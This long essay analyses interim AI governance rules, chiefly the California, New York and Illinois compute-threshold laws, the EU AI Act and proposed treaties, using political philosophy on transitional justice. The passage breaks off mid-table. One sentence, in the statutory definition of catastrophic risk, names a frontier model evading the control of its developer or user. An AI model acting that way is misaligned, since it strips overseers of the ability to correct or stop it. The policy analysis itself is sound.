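# Assessing interim and staged AI governance measures such as compute thresholds and licensing

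## What are interim frontier-AI rules, and what are they meant to lead to?

California, New York and Illinois impose special legal duties on developers that train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly a fifth of that threshold. Developers above the threshold must publish certain documents and report certain accidents, but they do not need permission to train or release the model. Supporters of such rules often concede that they are thin but defend them as a first step.

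An interim measure is a rule that lawmakers adopt expecting to replace, extend or withdraw it later. A staged measure belongs to a planned series of rules, with a date or a condition for moving to the next. Supporters expect an interim measure to lead to a fuller regime, meaning a more complete set of rules and institutions, but they disagree about what it should contain.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That definition is too vague for a statute, so all three states use training compute, which a lawyer can check. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to make the model, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It is a proxy for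 capability that becomes outdated as training methods improve. Belfield grants that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, and by then someone may have misused or stolen it.

Licensing is a stronger instrument, under which an activity such as a rocket launch may not begin or continue without an authority's permission. New York and Illinois have a provision that slightly resembles this. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's frontier-AI law, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains nearly the same sentence. But the provision amounts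 to registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, plus whatever else the agency's form requires, and neither text sets out grounds for the agency to reject a complete statement. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a company with $500 million in revenue that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000 in daily fines, less than 0.1% of its revenue.

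### The rules in December 2026

The four most relevant laws with compute thresholds are the three state acts and the European Union's AI Act, whose threshold is ten times lower. The text of the California act is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation. Under the state laws, a developer is "large" if its group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

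| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for large developers | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework and comply with it | In force since January 2026 |
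| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The state duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination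 or job losses.

New York's law was close to taking effect as 2026 ended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The whole article takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official index of the code, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

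Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, but the enacted text doesn't require independent audits until a year later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* mentions the audits alongside the 2027 effective date, which could easily suggest that they start then too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the later date. So in December 2026 no frontier developer in the United States was yet required by state law to undergo an outside audit of this kind.

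### By law, by plan, by intention

People call all of these rules first steps, but a rule can be provisional in ways that bind lawmakers to very different degrees.

Some rules are provisional by law because their text includes a review date or a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. California's and New York's frontier-AI duties have no expiry date, but they are subject to annual reviews. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Legislature is free to ignore these recommendations. New York's new AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders any recommended changes each year from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. New York's act also lets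 its office consider additional reporting and publication requirements without a new vote by lawmakers.

A federal law could also replace some state requirements. California and New York may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. In Illinois, a qualifying federal rule can substitute for the act more broadly, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

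Other rules are designed to be provisional. Illinois is again an example, requiring filing in 2027, then frameworks and audits in 2028. Because the second stage is already law, opponents would have to pass legislation to stop it.

A practical test is what happens if the legislature does nothing. A rule with a sunset clause ends, a plan like Illinois's moves to its next stage, and a rule with a review clause stays as it was after a report is delivered. Review clauses are the most common of these mechanisms in the three state laws, and they are much weaker than the word "provisional" suggests.

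The legally weakest kind of interim rule is one that is provisional only in its supporters' stated intentions. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and Hochul told reporters that New York was building a national model. Both statements are about the rule spreading to more places, which could happen without it ever becoming stricter. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, in remarks reported by the Daily Herald, defended the law as it stands, describing "thoughtful guardrails" as the alternative to letting a handful of actors evade accountability. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* comes closer to describing a sequence, in which California starts with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. In its findings, the California Legislature accepted that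 smaller developers' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but this finding does not oblige anyone to legislate.

Belfield argues that once governments have set up the first structures, the people working within them will have their own reasons to plug gaps, align national standards and stop others from benefiting without complying. If he is right, the missing legal commitment matters less, because the first rule will create demand for the second. But he made this prediction in September 2024, counting partly on the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which a July 2026 comparison on Mondaq lists as rescinded.

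### Three destinations

#### A regulator that can refuse

Belfield sets out this route in the most detail. Companies first notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they must also submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, the kind of structured argument a nuclear operator makes to show that a plant is acceptably safe. Eventually the regulator must approve the run before it starts. Other duties also become stricter over time. Companies first tell the government how they protect their models from theft, and later must meet codified security standards. Reporting on large data centres expands to cover their usage, and inspections follow. Developers at first share only the results of their own safety tests, but later the regulator uses independent tests to decide whether to authorise release. To make companies take part, governments could make access to large quantities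 of advanced AI chips conditional on compliance.

The state laws already require developers to describe their security practices and summarise their risk assessments, which belong to the lower rungs of this ladder. But they don't require notice of a planned training run, which is Belfield's first step. The New York and Illinois filings identify the company but not what it is about to train, unless the agency's form goes beyond the items in the statute. None of the three acts contains a power to stop a model. Requiring approval would be a different kind of regulation from requiring a published framework, and the existing review clauses would not bring about that change.

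#### A treaty with a power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals for international agreements that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023, and proposes its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. States would agree on a compute threshold above which auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues also intend the treaty to be partly provisional, with some measures ready to apply immediately and a structure that can change as research proceeds.

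The case for an international agreement is that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, the harms would cross borders, and competing states may neglect safety if each regulates alone. Scholefield and colleagues see domestic thresholds as a precedent for such an agreement. The state laws are a precedent for using a compute threshold, but hardly for where to set it. Four of the treaty proposals in the review start regulating at lower levels, with Miotti and Wasil's at 10^21 operations, Bilge's at 10^23, Trager and colleagues' at 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI's at 10^25. The threshold in the three state laws is between ten and a hundred thousand times higher. Bilge would also prohibit training above 2.5 × 10^25, so a developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and breach that treaty while having no obligations under the state laws. Anyone who supports SB 53 as a step towards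 Bilge's treaty is relying on the threshold being lowered a great deal later.

A power to pause also depends on someone being able to tell when the risks are unacceptable. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Righetti, one of the researchers in the review, assumes that policymakers will have to demonstrate danger and looks for tests that would persuade them. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. Two treaties or two domestic regulators with the same threshold and the same audits, but different burdens of proof, would reach different decisions when an audit was inconclusive.

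#### Lighter rules, once the risks are clearer

Some people who support the present laws do not want either of these. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. His argument allows for the rules to shrink later, though it does not by itself imply that they should. If the first rule is meant to produce evidence, and that evidence is reassuring, the reasonable next step is to narrow the duties or let some of them lapse.

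In practice the easiest way to lighten these laws is to raise the threshold. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, according to the comparison on Mondaq, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If legislators leave the threshold alone, the laws will cover more models every year without anyone deciding that they should. California's review is partly meant to prevent this, since the department must advise on how to keep the definition limited to frontier models. Each increase in the threshold would exempt older models that are no safer than before. Yet SB 53 also includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day need their own legislation, so people could cite the statute to support either narrowing or expanding its coverage.

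### The question

These destinations conflict. A safety advocate who wants a regulator with the power to refuse approval may find SB 53 badly inadequate and support it anyway. A company lawyer who expects the risks to prove manageable may find it burdensome to report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but accept such duties because they are better than a licence. Each can call the law a first step, and at least one of them will be wrong about where it leads. Both are crediting the law with something that has not happened yet and that it may do little to bring about. When does being a first step justify a rule that is inadequate or burdensome by itself?

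## What makes an interim policy a justified step towards a fuller regime?

Political philosophers have debated a similar question for decades, though about unjust societies rather than AI. Most of the debate starts from John Rawls, who split the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory describes the most just society that people as they are could sustain. Nonideal theory starts from the present, where institutions are unjust and many people ignore the rules, and looks for a way to reach that society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls described nonideal theory as the study of how the long-term goal "might be achieved, or worked toward, usually in gradual steps". Jacob Barrett quotes this line in *Social Reform in a Complex World* (2020) when he sets out the position he goes on to criticise.

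Rawls held that steps towards justice must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. *Justice in Theory and Practice* calls this conception "transitional or dynamic" because it concerns how to move from injustice to justice. Similarly, a transitional standard is any test that evaluates a policy partly by whether it makes a better later arrangement more likely or brings it about sooner.

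The conditions also apply to frontier-AI laws, even though these laws are mainly about preventing deaths and only loosely about justice. Barrett leaves readers to supply their own criterion of justice, and someone who cares mostly about catastrophic risk can use that instead. But unlike a perfectly just society, which is worth having for its own sake, a licensing authority is worth having for what it prevents, so its supporters need to estimate how much it would prevent. Rawls never had to give that kind of estimate for justice.

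Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, finds two sorts of obstacle to justice in Rawls's work. Some would remain even if everyone meant well, such as poverty, inherited traditions or ignorance. Others come from people who recognise what justice requires and choose not to do it. In frontier AI, a regulator who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous faces the first sort, and a developer that understated its training compute to stay below a threshold would be an example of the second. An interim rule that produces evidence helps with ignorance but may do nothing about evasion.

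### Judging a step as part of a strategy

Rawls only sketched his three conditions, and A. John Simmons developed them in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). On Simmons's reading, as Hendrix explains it, a permissible policy does not infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests too deeply. Hendrix adds that neither Rawls nor Simmons says precisely how deep is too deep. A possible policy has some chance of being adopted under current political conditions, and an effective one is likely to move things in the right direction. Simmons also takes from Rawls a fourth condition, that reformers should reduce more grievous injustices before less grievous ones.

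Simmons holds that a policy must be possible and effective as part of a strategy for eliminating all of a society's injustices, so success against one of them is not enough. He calls this "strongly transitional" and contrasts its integrated goal with a piecemeal one.

California's SB 53 was politically possible, since it passed, and it may also be effective in the everyday sense, if having to publish a safety framework makes developers more careful. But both could be true even if the law did nothing to bring an inspecting or licensing authority closer, so anyone who defends it as a step towards such an authority needs a further argument.

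Simmons is so demanding because a reform that corrects one injustice may, in words Barrett quotes from him, "retard", "stall" or "permanently block" movement towards overall justice. Justice in one area of life may depend on what happens in another, and a reform can provoke a reaction that leaves things worse than before.

This could happen with AI. Suppose a legislature wants to end secrecy about AI accidents. To win enough votes for a reporting duty, the sponsors accept a clause that bars state agencies from placing any further duties on developers for ten years. The bill ends the secrecy, but it also rules out a regulator for a decade, unless a later legislature repeals the clause over the objections of companies that have come to rely on it. Someone who judged the bill only by its effect on secrecy would miss this and call it a clear success.

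Simmons accepts that it can therefore be right to choose the policy that is morally worse in the short term, if the better one would permanently close off a path. In the example, this means voting against the bill and tolerating unreported accidents for longer. The people hurt by those accidents would suffer for the sake of a benefit that goes to others later, if it comes at all. Here the fourth condition can conflict with the integrated goal, because dealing with the most grievous injustice first may not be the quickest way to end all injustices.

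Simmons also treats whether a policy is permissible, and how grievous an injustice is, as questions for moral and political philosophy. He leaves it to political scientists, economists and psychologists who know the particular society to judge whether a policy is possible and likely to work. The claim that a particular compute threshold will lead to licensing is therefore an empirical forecast, and being right about the merits of licensing is no evidence for it.

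### The route as well as the goal

According to Barrett, Allen Buchanan argues in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) that a long-term goal must be feasible in two senses. There must be some causal path to it, and people must be able to reach it by morally permissible means.

Buchanan's condition resembles Rawls's first condition, but it applies to the goal as well as to each step. Suppose the only way to get a treaty with the power to pause AI development were for a few governments to let a preventable disaster happen, so that a frightened public demanded action. Rawls's condition already forbids that step. Buchanan's also implies that if there were no other route, the treaty would be the wrong goal, however good life under it might be, and reformers should look for the best arrangement they could reach by permissible means. This argument is only as strong as the claim that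 no other route exists, which is very hard to establish, and a permissible route may open later.

Ordinary interim rules usually raise less dramatic moral questions, about people who bear a burden now for the sake of a regime that may never arrive. A company that has to report an incident within 72 hours bears such a burden, as does a small developer that cannot afford to comply with a rule meant for large ones. Barrett prefers to measure progress without counting moral burdens, and to weigh them against it separately. That seems right for burdens like a filing deadline, which a large enough benefit can justify, but not for all of them. If an interim rule let inspectors read users' private conversations without any legal check, its defenders could not answer the objection merely by pointing out that it also made a treaty more likely.

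### Comparing what is on offer

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticises the habit of starting from a description of perfectly just institutions, which he thinks reformers can do without. As Valentini states Sen's view, knowing what a perfectly just society would look like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing the options people actually have. Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* recounts his analogy with paintings. People can judge whether a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh without an idea of the perfect picture, and that idea wouldn't be enough to rank them anyway, since each might fall short of it in a different way. Sen also allows incomplete rankings, so people can be sure of some comparisons while leaving others open. In practice, he recommends removing injustices that people can already recognise.

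Sen's approach is attractive for AI policy because a safety advocate and a company lawyer who disagree about where SB 53 should lead might still both think it better than no law. If so, they can both support it under this approach without resolving their other disagreements.

But such comparison is less helpful when one option affects which options will be available later. Sen pointed out that one can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Simmons replied that this is fine for measuring mountains, but a climber hoping to reach the highest summit also needs to know which of the lower peaks lies on the way. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a reply on the blog Crooked Timber, makes a related objection. Theorists of justice also have to say what to do when a society could become more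 just in the long run, but only if one generation makes sacrifices for later ones. Comparing how just the options are now does not answer that question.

Sen and Simmons are closer than they seem, though, because someone who compares options can also count their later effects. A legislator can ask which of two bills makes an effective regulator more likely, and can think such a regulator much better than none, without claiming that it belongs to the best possible regime. She only needs a later arrangement that she has reason to value. One can therefore accept both Sen's idea that policies compete with available alternatives and Simmons's idea that the comparison has to include where each policy leads.

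### Looking like the goal and getting closer to it

Counting how many features of the fuller regime a bill already contains is a tempting way to judge where the bill will lead, but it can mislead. By that count, if the goal is a licensing authority with inspectors and the power to refuse licenses, a bill with two of these features would seem further along than a bill with one.

Barrett explains that this shortcut fails because institutions affect one another. If they did not, every feature borrowed from the goal would be an improvement and would leave one fewer change to make. He distinguishes two kinds of interaction. The first is combinatorial complexity, in which two changes that are each good alone may be bad together. This generalises what economists call the theory of second best. The second, which matters more here, is transitional complexity, in which one change can make a later change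 easier or harder.

His example is immigration and welfare. Suppose that opening a country's borders and expanding its welfare programmes would both make it more just. Opening the borders first might still make it harder to expand the welfare programmes, if immigration weakens public support for them, as some evidence suggests.

Barrett describes some general ways that one change can affect later ones. Lock-in occurs when a change prevents further changes, often because it creates interest groups that can defend the new status quo. Backlash occurs when people try to reverse a change or make other changes that undercut it, as happened with Prohibition in the United States. Reforms can also alter the rules for changing rules. New York's frontier-AI act does this to a small extent by giving its AI office some room to add requirements. California's reviewers lack that room, so the next change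 may be easier in New York.

An interim measure's resemblance to the fuller regime can be a misleading guide to whether it will lead there. Of everything in the state laws, the disclosure statement in New York and Illinois looks most like a licence. It might lead to one if the office that collects the statements learns what else it needs to ask and gets the power to act on the answers. It might also let legislators tell voters that the state already controls who may deploy these models. Hiring government scientists who can evaluate frontier models looks nothing like licensing, but it might do more to bring a working licensing authority closer, because an authority without such people could not judge an application. Sometimes even a step that makes a country's rules look less like the intended regime is progress. For example, a patchwork of conflicting state laws is very different from a single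 national regulator, but it may persuade companies to ask Congress for one.

Barrett therefore counts a reform as progress towards a goal if it shortens the time needed to reach the goal or raises the probability of ever reaching it. These two criteria can conflict. A revolutionary path may be faster if it works, but less likely to work than an incremental one. Barrett sets this conflict aside by assuming that reformers have already decided how to combine the two criteria.

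For a practical decision, the simplest approach is to compare the options' chances of success by a fixed date, but the choice of date can decide the result. For example, an ambitious campaign might have a 20% chance of producing a licensing authority by 2030 and no chance after that, because failure would discredit the idea. A gradual campaign might have a 5% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. The ambitious campaign is better by 15 percentage points for someone who cares only about 2030, but the gradual one is better by 30 points for someone who can wait until 2040. People who expect AI to become far more dangerous within a few years have a reason to choose the earlier date, and they should say that they are doing so.

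A transitional standard makes a difference only where immediate benefit and later progress require different policies. If every improvement were also progress towards something better, solving the problems at hand would be enough. Barrett points out that the philosophers who want reformers to pursue an ideal claim only that progress sometimes outweighs an immediate gain. He doubts that anyone can forecast progress towards a distant ideal well enough to act on it, but his distinction between immediate gain and progress is just as useful for a goal ten years away.

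### What stands in the way

Anyone forecasting progress towards a fuller regime needs to explain what is preventing it now. Hendrix complains that moral philosophers rarely do this, and offers three deliberately simplified explanations. In the first, taken from John Stuart Mill, the main obstacle is custom, meaning old ideas that survive because nobody has examined them properly. In the second, from Marx, the main obstacle is material, and people's beliefs mostly follow from how the economy is organised. In the third, from Michel Foucault, institutions and accepted knowledge sustain each other.

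Each account gives a different forecast for the same law, such as one that requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. If stricter regulation is missing mainly because legislators and voters don't understand the risks, then publication should help, and a few alarming reports could help a lot. If it is missing because wealthy companies have an interest in preventing it, then publication changes little unless it also changes those interests or strengthens someone who can oppose them. On the third account, the law might teach the future regulator to see the risks as the companies do, because developers write the frameworks and regulators learn what counts as good safety practice by reading them. Supporters of "transparency first" usually assume the Millian forecast, often without saying so.

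In the 1960s, the French social philosopher André Gorz distinguished two kinds of reform by whether they change who holds power. A reformist reform works within what the existing system treats as practical. A non-reformist reform starts from what people need and alters who holds power so that further changes become possible. A reform's size doesn't determine which kind it is, since a small change in who may see the accounts can shift power, while a large spending programme can leave it where it was.

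Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, applies this distinction to technologies such as pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another offence if released. Engineers can make the software more accurate, or make its errors fall more evenly across racial groups. These changes improve how courts decide whom to jail before trial, but they leave the jailing in place, and Green worries that they make it look more scientific and so harder to challenge. Someone whose aim was to jail fewer people might put the same effort into something else.

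Most of the state duties on frontier developers are reformist by Gorz's test, since the developer still decides whether to train and release the model. Illinois's audits go slightly further because they bring in an outsider to check. But whether a rule is reformist does not settle whether it makes progress in Barrett's sense. A reform that takes power away from companies may provoke enough backlash to delay further reform by years, and a dull technical reform may train the staff a later regulator depends on. Gorz's distinction is best read as a hypothesis about what makes further reform more likely, and it has to be checked case by case.

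### A worked example

A little arithmetic helps to show how these considerations fit together. The formula here is only an illustration, and none of the philosophers above uses it:

net gain = (B_I − B_A) + (p_I − p_A) × V

I stands for the interim rule and A for the best available alternative. B is the immediate benefit of each, minus its burdens. The chance of reaching the fuller regime by a stated date is p, and V is the value of reaching it by then, on the same scale as B. The first bracket is roughly the comparison Sen's approach would give if limited to immediate effects, and the second part covers what Simmons and Barrett add.

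Suppose the interim rule's immediate benefit is 2 units greater than the alternative's, the fuller regime is worth 100 units, and the chance of reaching that regime under the alternative is 0.30.

| Chance of the fuller regime with the interim rule | Immediate gain | Change in later prospects | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | +2 | −0.03 × 100 = −3 | −1 |
| 0.28 | +2 | −0.02 × 100 = −2 | 0 |
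| 0.31 | +2 | +0.01 × 100 = +1 | +3 |

The break-even fall in p, the chance of the fuller regime, is the immediate gain divided by V, which here is 2/100. The interim rule is worth having only if it lowers that chance by less than two percentage points.

This figure depends heavily on V. If the fuller regime is worth only 20, the rule can lower its chance by ten percentage points before the loss cancels the gain. If it is worth 1,000, a drop of 0.2 percentage points cancels the gain, and no political scientist could detect a change that small. People who value the fuller regime most must therefore rely most on guesswork when they judge an interim rule.

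The company lawyer can use the same formula with a negative V. If she thinks licensing would do as much harm as the safety advocate thinks it would do good, her V is −100. A rule that cuts the chance of licensing from 0.30 to 0.27 is then worth −1 to the advocate and +5 to her.

Whether an interim rule is justified depends as much on the alternative as on the rule itself. In the table, the alternative, A, might be doing nothing. But suppose that a stronger bill has a realistic prospect next year, and that waiting for it would put the chance of the fuller regime at 0.35. The rule in the last row would then have a net gain of −2 instead of 3, because it would keep its immediate advantage of 2 but lose 0.04 × 100 = 4 on later prospects. The figure of 0.35 has to allow for the possibility that the stronger bill fails, or the comparison will treat the bill as if it were certain to pass. Advocates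 of interim rules tend to compare them with doing nothing, while critics tend to compare them with the bill they would have written themselves, and either choice can determine the conclusion in advance.

The formula cannot test whether a policy is permissible. Suppose officials know of a dangerous flaw in a widely used model and keep quiet, hoping that an accident will discredit the current weak rules. Their silence does 5 units more harm than disclosing the flaw and raises the chance of the fuller regime by ten percentage points. The formula gives −5 + 10 = +5, even though the officials have done something terrible. Adding a fixed penalty for the wrong does not solve the problem, because a large enough V can outweigh it. The formula also ignores who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. It makes more sense to rule out impermissible options first and then compare those that remain.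 The alternative against which an interim policy is judged should also be permissible, since a rule doesn't become a bad choice because lawmakers could have achieved more by doing something wrong.

### Questions to ask about an interim rule

The most useful order is to start with the alternative, because the answers to the other questions depend on it.

1. **What would happen otherwise?** This should be a particular bill, agreement or delay, with an honest estimate of its chance of succeeding. "Something stronger" is not an alternative until someone can say who would vote for it.
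2. **What does the rule achieve by itself?** Count the harm it prevents and the burdens it creates on the assumption that no later stage ever arrives. A rule that does well on this count needs much less help from predictions about the future.
3. **What does it do to later options?** Ask who will have a reason to defend the rule as it stands, and who will gain the information, staff or legal powers to go further. Its supporters should name the fuller regime they have in mind and a date by which they expect it, and say how the rule makes it likelier by then.
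4. **Is the route permissible?** Look at what the rule does to people in the meantime, including those who will never benefit from the fuller regime, and at anything its supporters are counting on to get from one stage to the next. If the plan depends on a disaster to create the political will, there is a large difference between preparing for one and allowing it to happen.

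## Can a policy's direction be judged when the goal is disputed or changing?

A bill on frontier AI usually needs votes from people who disagree about which fuller regime should eventually follow, or who have none in mind. Each can ask whether the bill makes their own goal more likely. It is harder to say whether a bill can be a step forward for all of them at once, or what its supporters should do if they later decide their goal was wrong.

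### A sure gain or a distant goal

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that people understand institutions like their own fairly well and very different ones badly. Sometimes the best reform within reach leads away from the ideal. Reformers then have to choose between a fairly certain local gain and an ideal they may have got wrong.

Suppose a legislature can pass a law requiring yearly outside audits of AI developers only if the law also shields audited companies from lawsuits. The audits would almost certainly catch some careless practices. But one legislator thinks the best regime would rely heavily on victims being able to sue, so she sees the shield as a step back. She has to weigh audits she can have this year against a liability system that might not work as she imagines.

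This choice is often avoidable. If the audits can pass without the shield, she doesn't have to choose, so she should first find out whether they can. She might also persuade the sponsors to let the shield expire after three years, which would give her the audits without permanently giving up the courts. Many measures help both now and later. Government scientists who can test a model are useful today, and a licensing authority, a treaty body and a light-touch regulator would all need them.

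Some philosophers reply more generally that an ideal doesn't have to be a complete blueprint, and that reformers could aim at a few features any acceptable regime would have. This is of limited help, because the features one can be sure of are mostly obvious without a theory of ideal AI governance. For example, a regulator should clearly hear about accidents. The less obvious features depend on one another. Whether audit reports should be public, for instance, depends on what else stops attackers from exploiting the weaknesses that auditors find.

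If the sponsors will accept only a permanent shield, the legislator still faces Gaus's choice, and how she should decide depends on how well she can forecast.

### Forecasting the goal and the route

Reformers would need to know which regime is best, whether anyone can get there, and which steps lead towards it before giving up a fairly certain gain for the sake of an ideal. Barrett argues that they can't know any of these with enough confidence.

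His doubts about the first come from Gaus. People can check predictions about an existing institution's effects against what happens and correct their model, but they can't do this for an institution that exists only on paper. A mistake about one part of it also spreads to predictions about every connected part, which Gaus calls error inflation. One can predict the effect of shortening a reporting deadline with some confidence. Predicting the combined effect of a new deadline, new liability rules and state control of AI chips is far harder, and harder than predicting each effect separately.

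David Wiens argues that whether a distant goal is achievable depends on many variables that affect one another, and on early events that close off later paths. He concludes, in a line Barrett quotes, that judging the feasibility of any particular long-range objective is "beyond human cognitive capacity". To know whether a treaty with the power to pause AI development will be feasible in 2045, we would have to know which countries will lead in AI by then, where the chip factories will be, and whether inspectors will be able to detect a secret training run.

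Barrett adds the doubt about the route. Suppose someone expects California's reporting duty to lead to a treaty in five steps. The reports reveal serious dangers, the public becomes alarmed, Congress creates a regulator, allied governments copy it, and the United States and China agree to inspections. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it would be about 11%. These figures apply only to this route, since a treaty could come about in other ways. But a supporter who justifies the reporting duty by this route is relying on all five steps.

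This objection may apply less strongly to AI policy. Barrett criticizes the pursuit of a perfectly just society, which is much further off than a licensing authority in 2035. Gaus, drawing on Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, accepted that the best forecasters can do well on some questions five or even ten years ahead, though little better than chance much beyond that. Many goals in AI policy fall within ten years, but ten years of AI development may bring more surprises than ten years of pension reform.

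If the stakes are enormous, even a slight increase in the chance of a good regime is worth a large sacrifice, provided we know it is an increase. But if the best guess is that a bill raises the chance by one percentage point, and the true effect could easily be anywhere from four points down to six points up, the expected gain depends almost entirely on a guess about whether the bill helps or hurts. Higher stakes make the estimated gain larger but no more reliable. Such a weak forecast can still reasonably settle a choice between two bills that are equally good in the short term, but it is a poor reason to reject the audits.

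### When the goal moves

Karl Popper made a different objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that would apply even to good forecasters. If reformers revise their final aim along the way, the steps they have already taken may lead away from the new one. They can change course, but they may revise the new aim too.

A policy's aim can move because people change their minds about what they want, or because the world changes and the same purpose now needs different institutions. The second is the more obvious danger for AI rules. Anton Leicht wrote *A Moving Target* just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He argues that any major AI law depends on a snapshot of where the technology seems to be going.

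Leicht's main example is the EU AI Act. Its drafters first concentrated on AI systems in particular uses. After powerful general-purpose models arrived, they added provisions for those models late in the process, including a compute threshold and duties that apply before release. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, and to release improvements continually. Leicht thinks this made the new provisions burdensome and confusing, so officials had to adjust again through a code of practice.

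Leicht also explains why lawmakers can't wait for a clear signal. They can see where companies are building data centres, but the same chips can serve very different methods, and lawmakers could not have predicted the shift to longer reasoning from public data on computing power. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to measure, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in ability has caused harm. He concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively, but he opposes a moratorium because governments may need to act at short notice.

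The European story supports only part of the objection. The drafters changed their minds about what to regulate, but their broad purpose of protecting people from dangerous AI hardly changed. So one could answer Popper by committing firmly to the purpose while staying flexible about the means. But that purpose is too broad to settle whether to set up a licensing office, for example, and a purpose detailed enough to settle it would again be open to change.

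Even so, there are good reasons to describe an ideal regime for AI. The description can serve as a checklist. Comparing the state laws with the sequence Belfield proposes, for example, shows that none of them requires notice of a training run. It can also suggest options that nobody would reach by amending current law. Leicht gives a political reason. He thinks opponents of the moratorium would have had an easier time if they could have named the laws they hoped to pass, because a politician who takes up an issue wants a solution to campaign for. He admits that some people objected to this, and that many lukewarm supporters prefer the smallest possible programme. None of these uses requires anyone to give up a sure gain for the ideal, so the objections of Barrett and Popper do not rule them out.

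### Judging direction from many starting points

People who disagree about a goal might still agree on which direction to move. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn look for such directions in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018). They assume, without arguing for it, that machines far more intelligent than humans could arrive this century, and ask how that possibility should change the policies people already favour, whatever those are.

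Their example is economic equality. Let X be how much emphasis someone thinks governments should normally give it, and let Y be the special circumstances advanced AI would create. The method looks for a simple function f such that the person should give equality emphasis f_Y(X) in those circumstances. The function might add the same amount to everyone's X. An egalitarian and a libertarian would then still disagree about equality, but both should care about it more. The name "vector field" comes from picturing an arrow at every starting position, showing which way to move.

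One of their conclusions is that governments should care more than usual about being able to decide quickly, because events could unfold very fast. This includes global decisions that would normally take years of treaty negotiations.

Even when everyone's views shift in the same direction, people may not support the same bill. Suppose three legislators rate the power of government inspectors from 0 to 10. The current level is 2, and each legislator prefers whichever law is closer to her favourite level. Learning about advanced AI raises each legislator's favourite level by 2.

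| Legislator | Favourite level before | Favourite level after | Bill raising the level to 3 | Bill raising the level to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about government | 1 | 3 | Supports | Opposes |
| Moderate | 4 | 6 | Supports | Supports |
| Keen on inspection | 8 | 10 | Supports | Supports |

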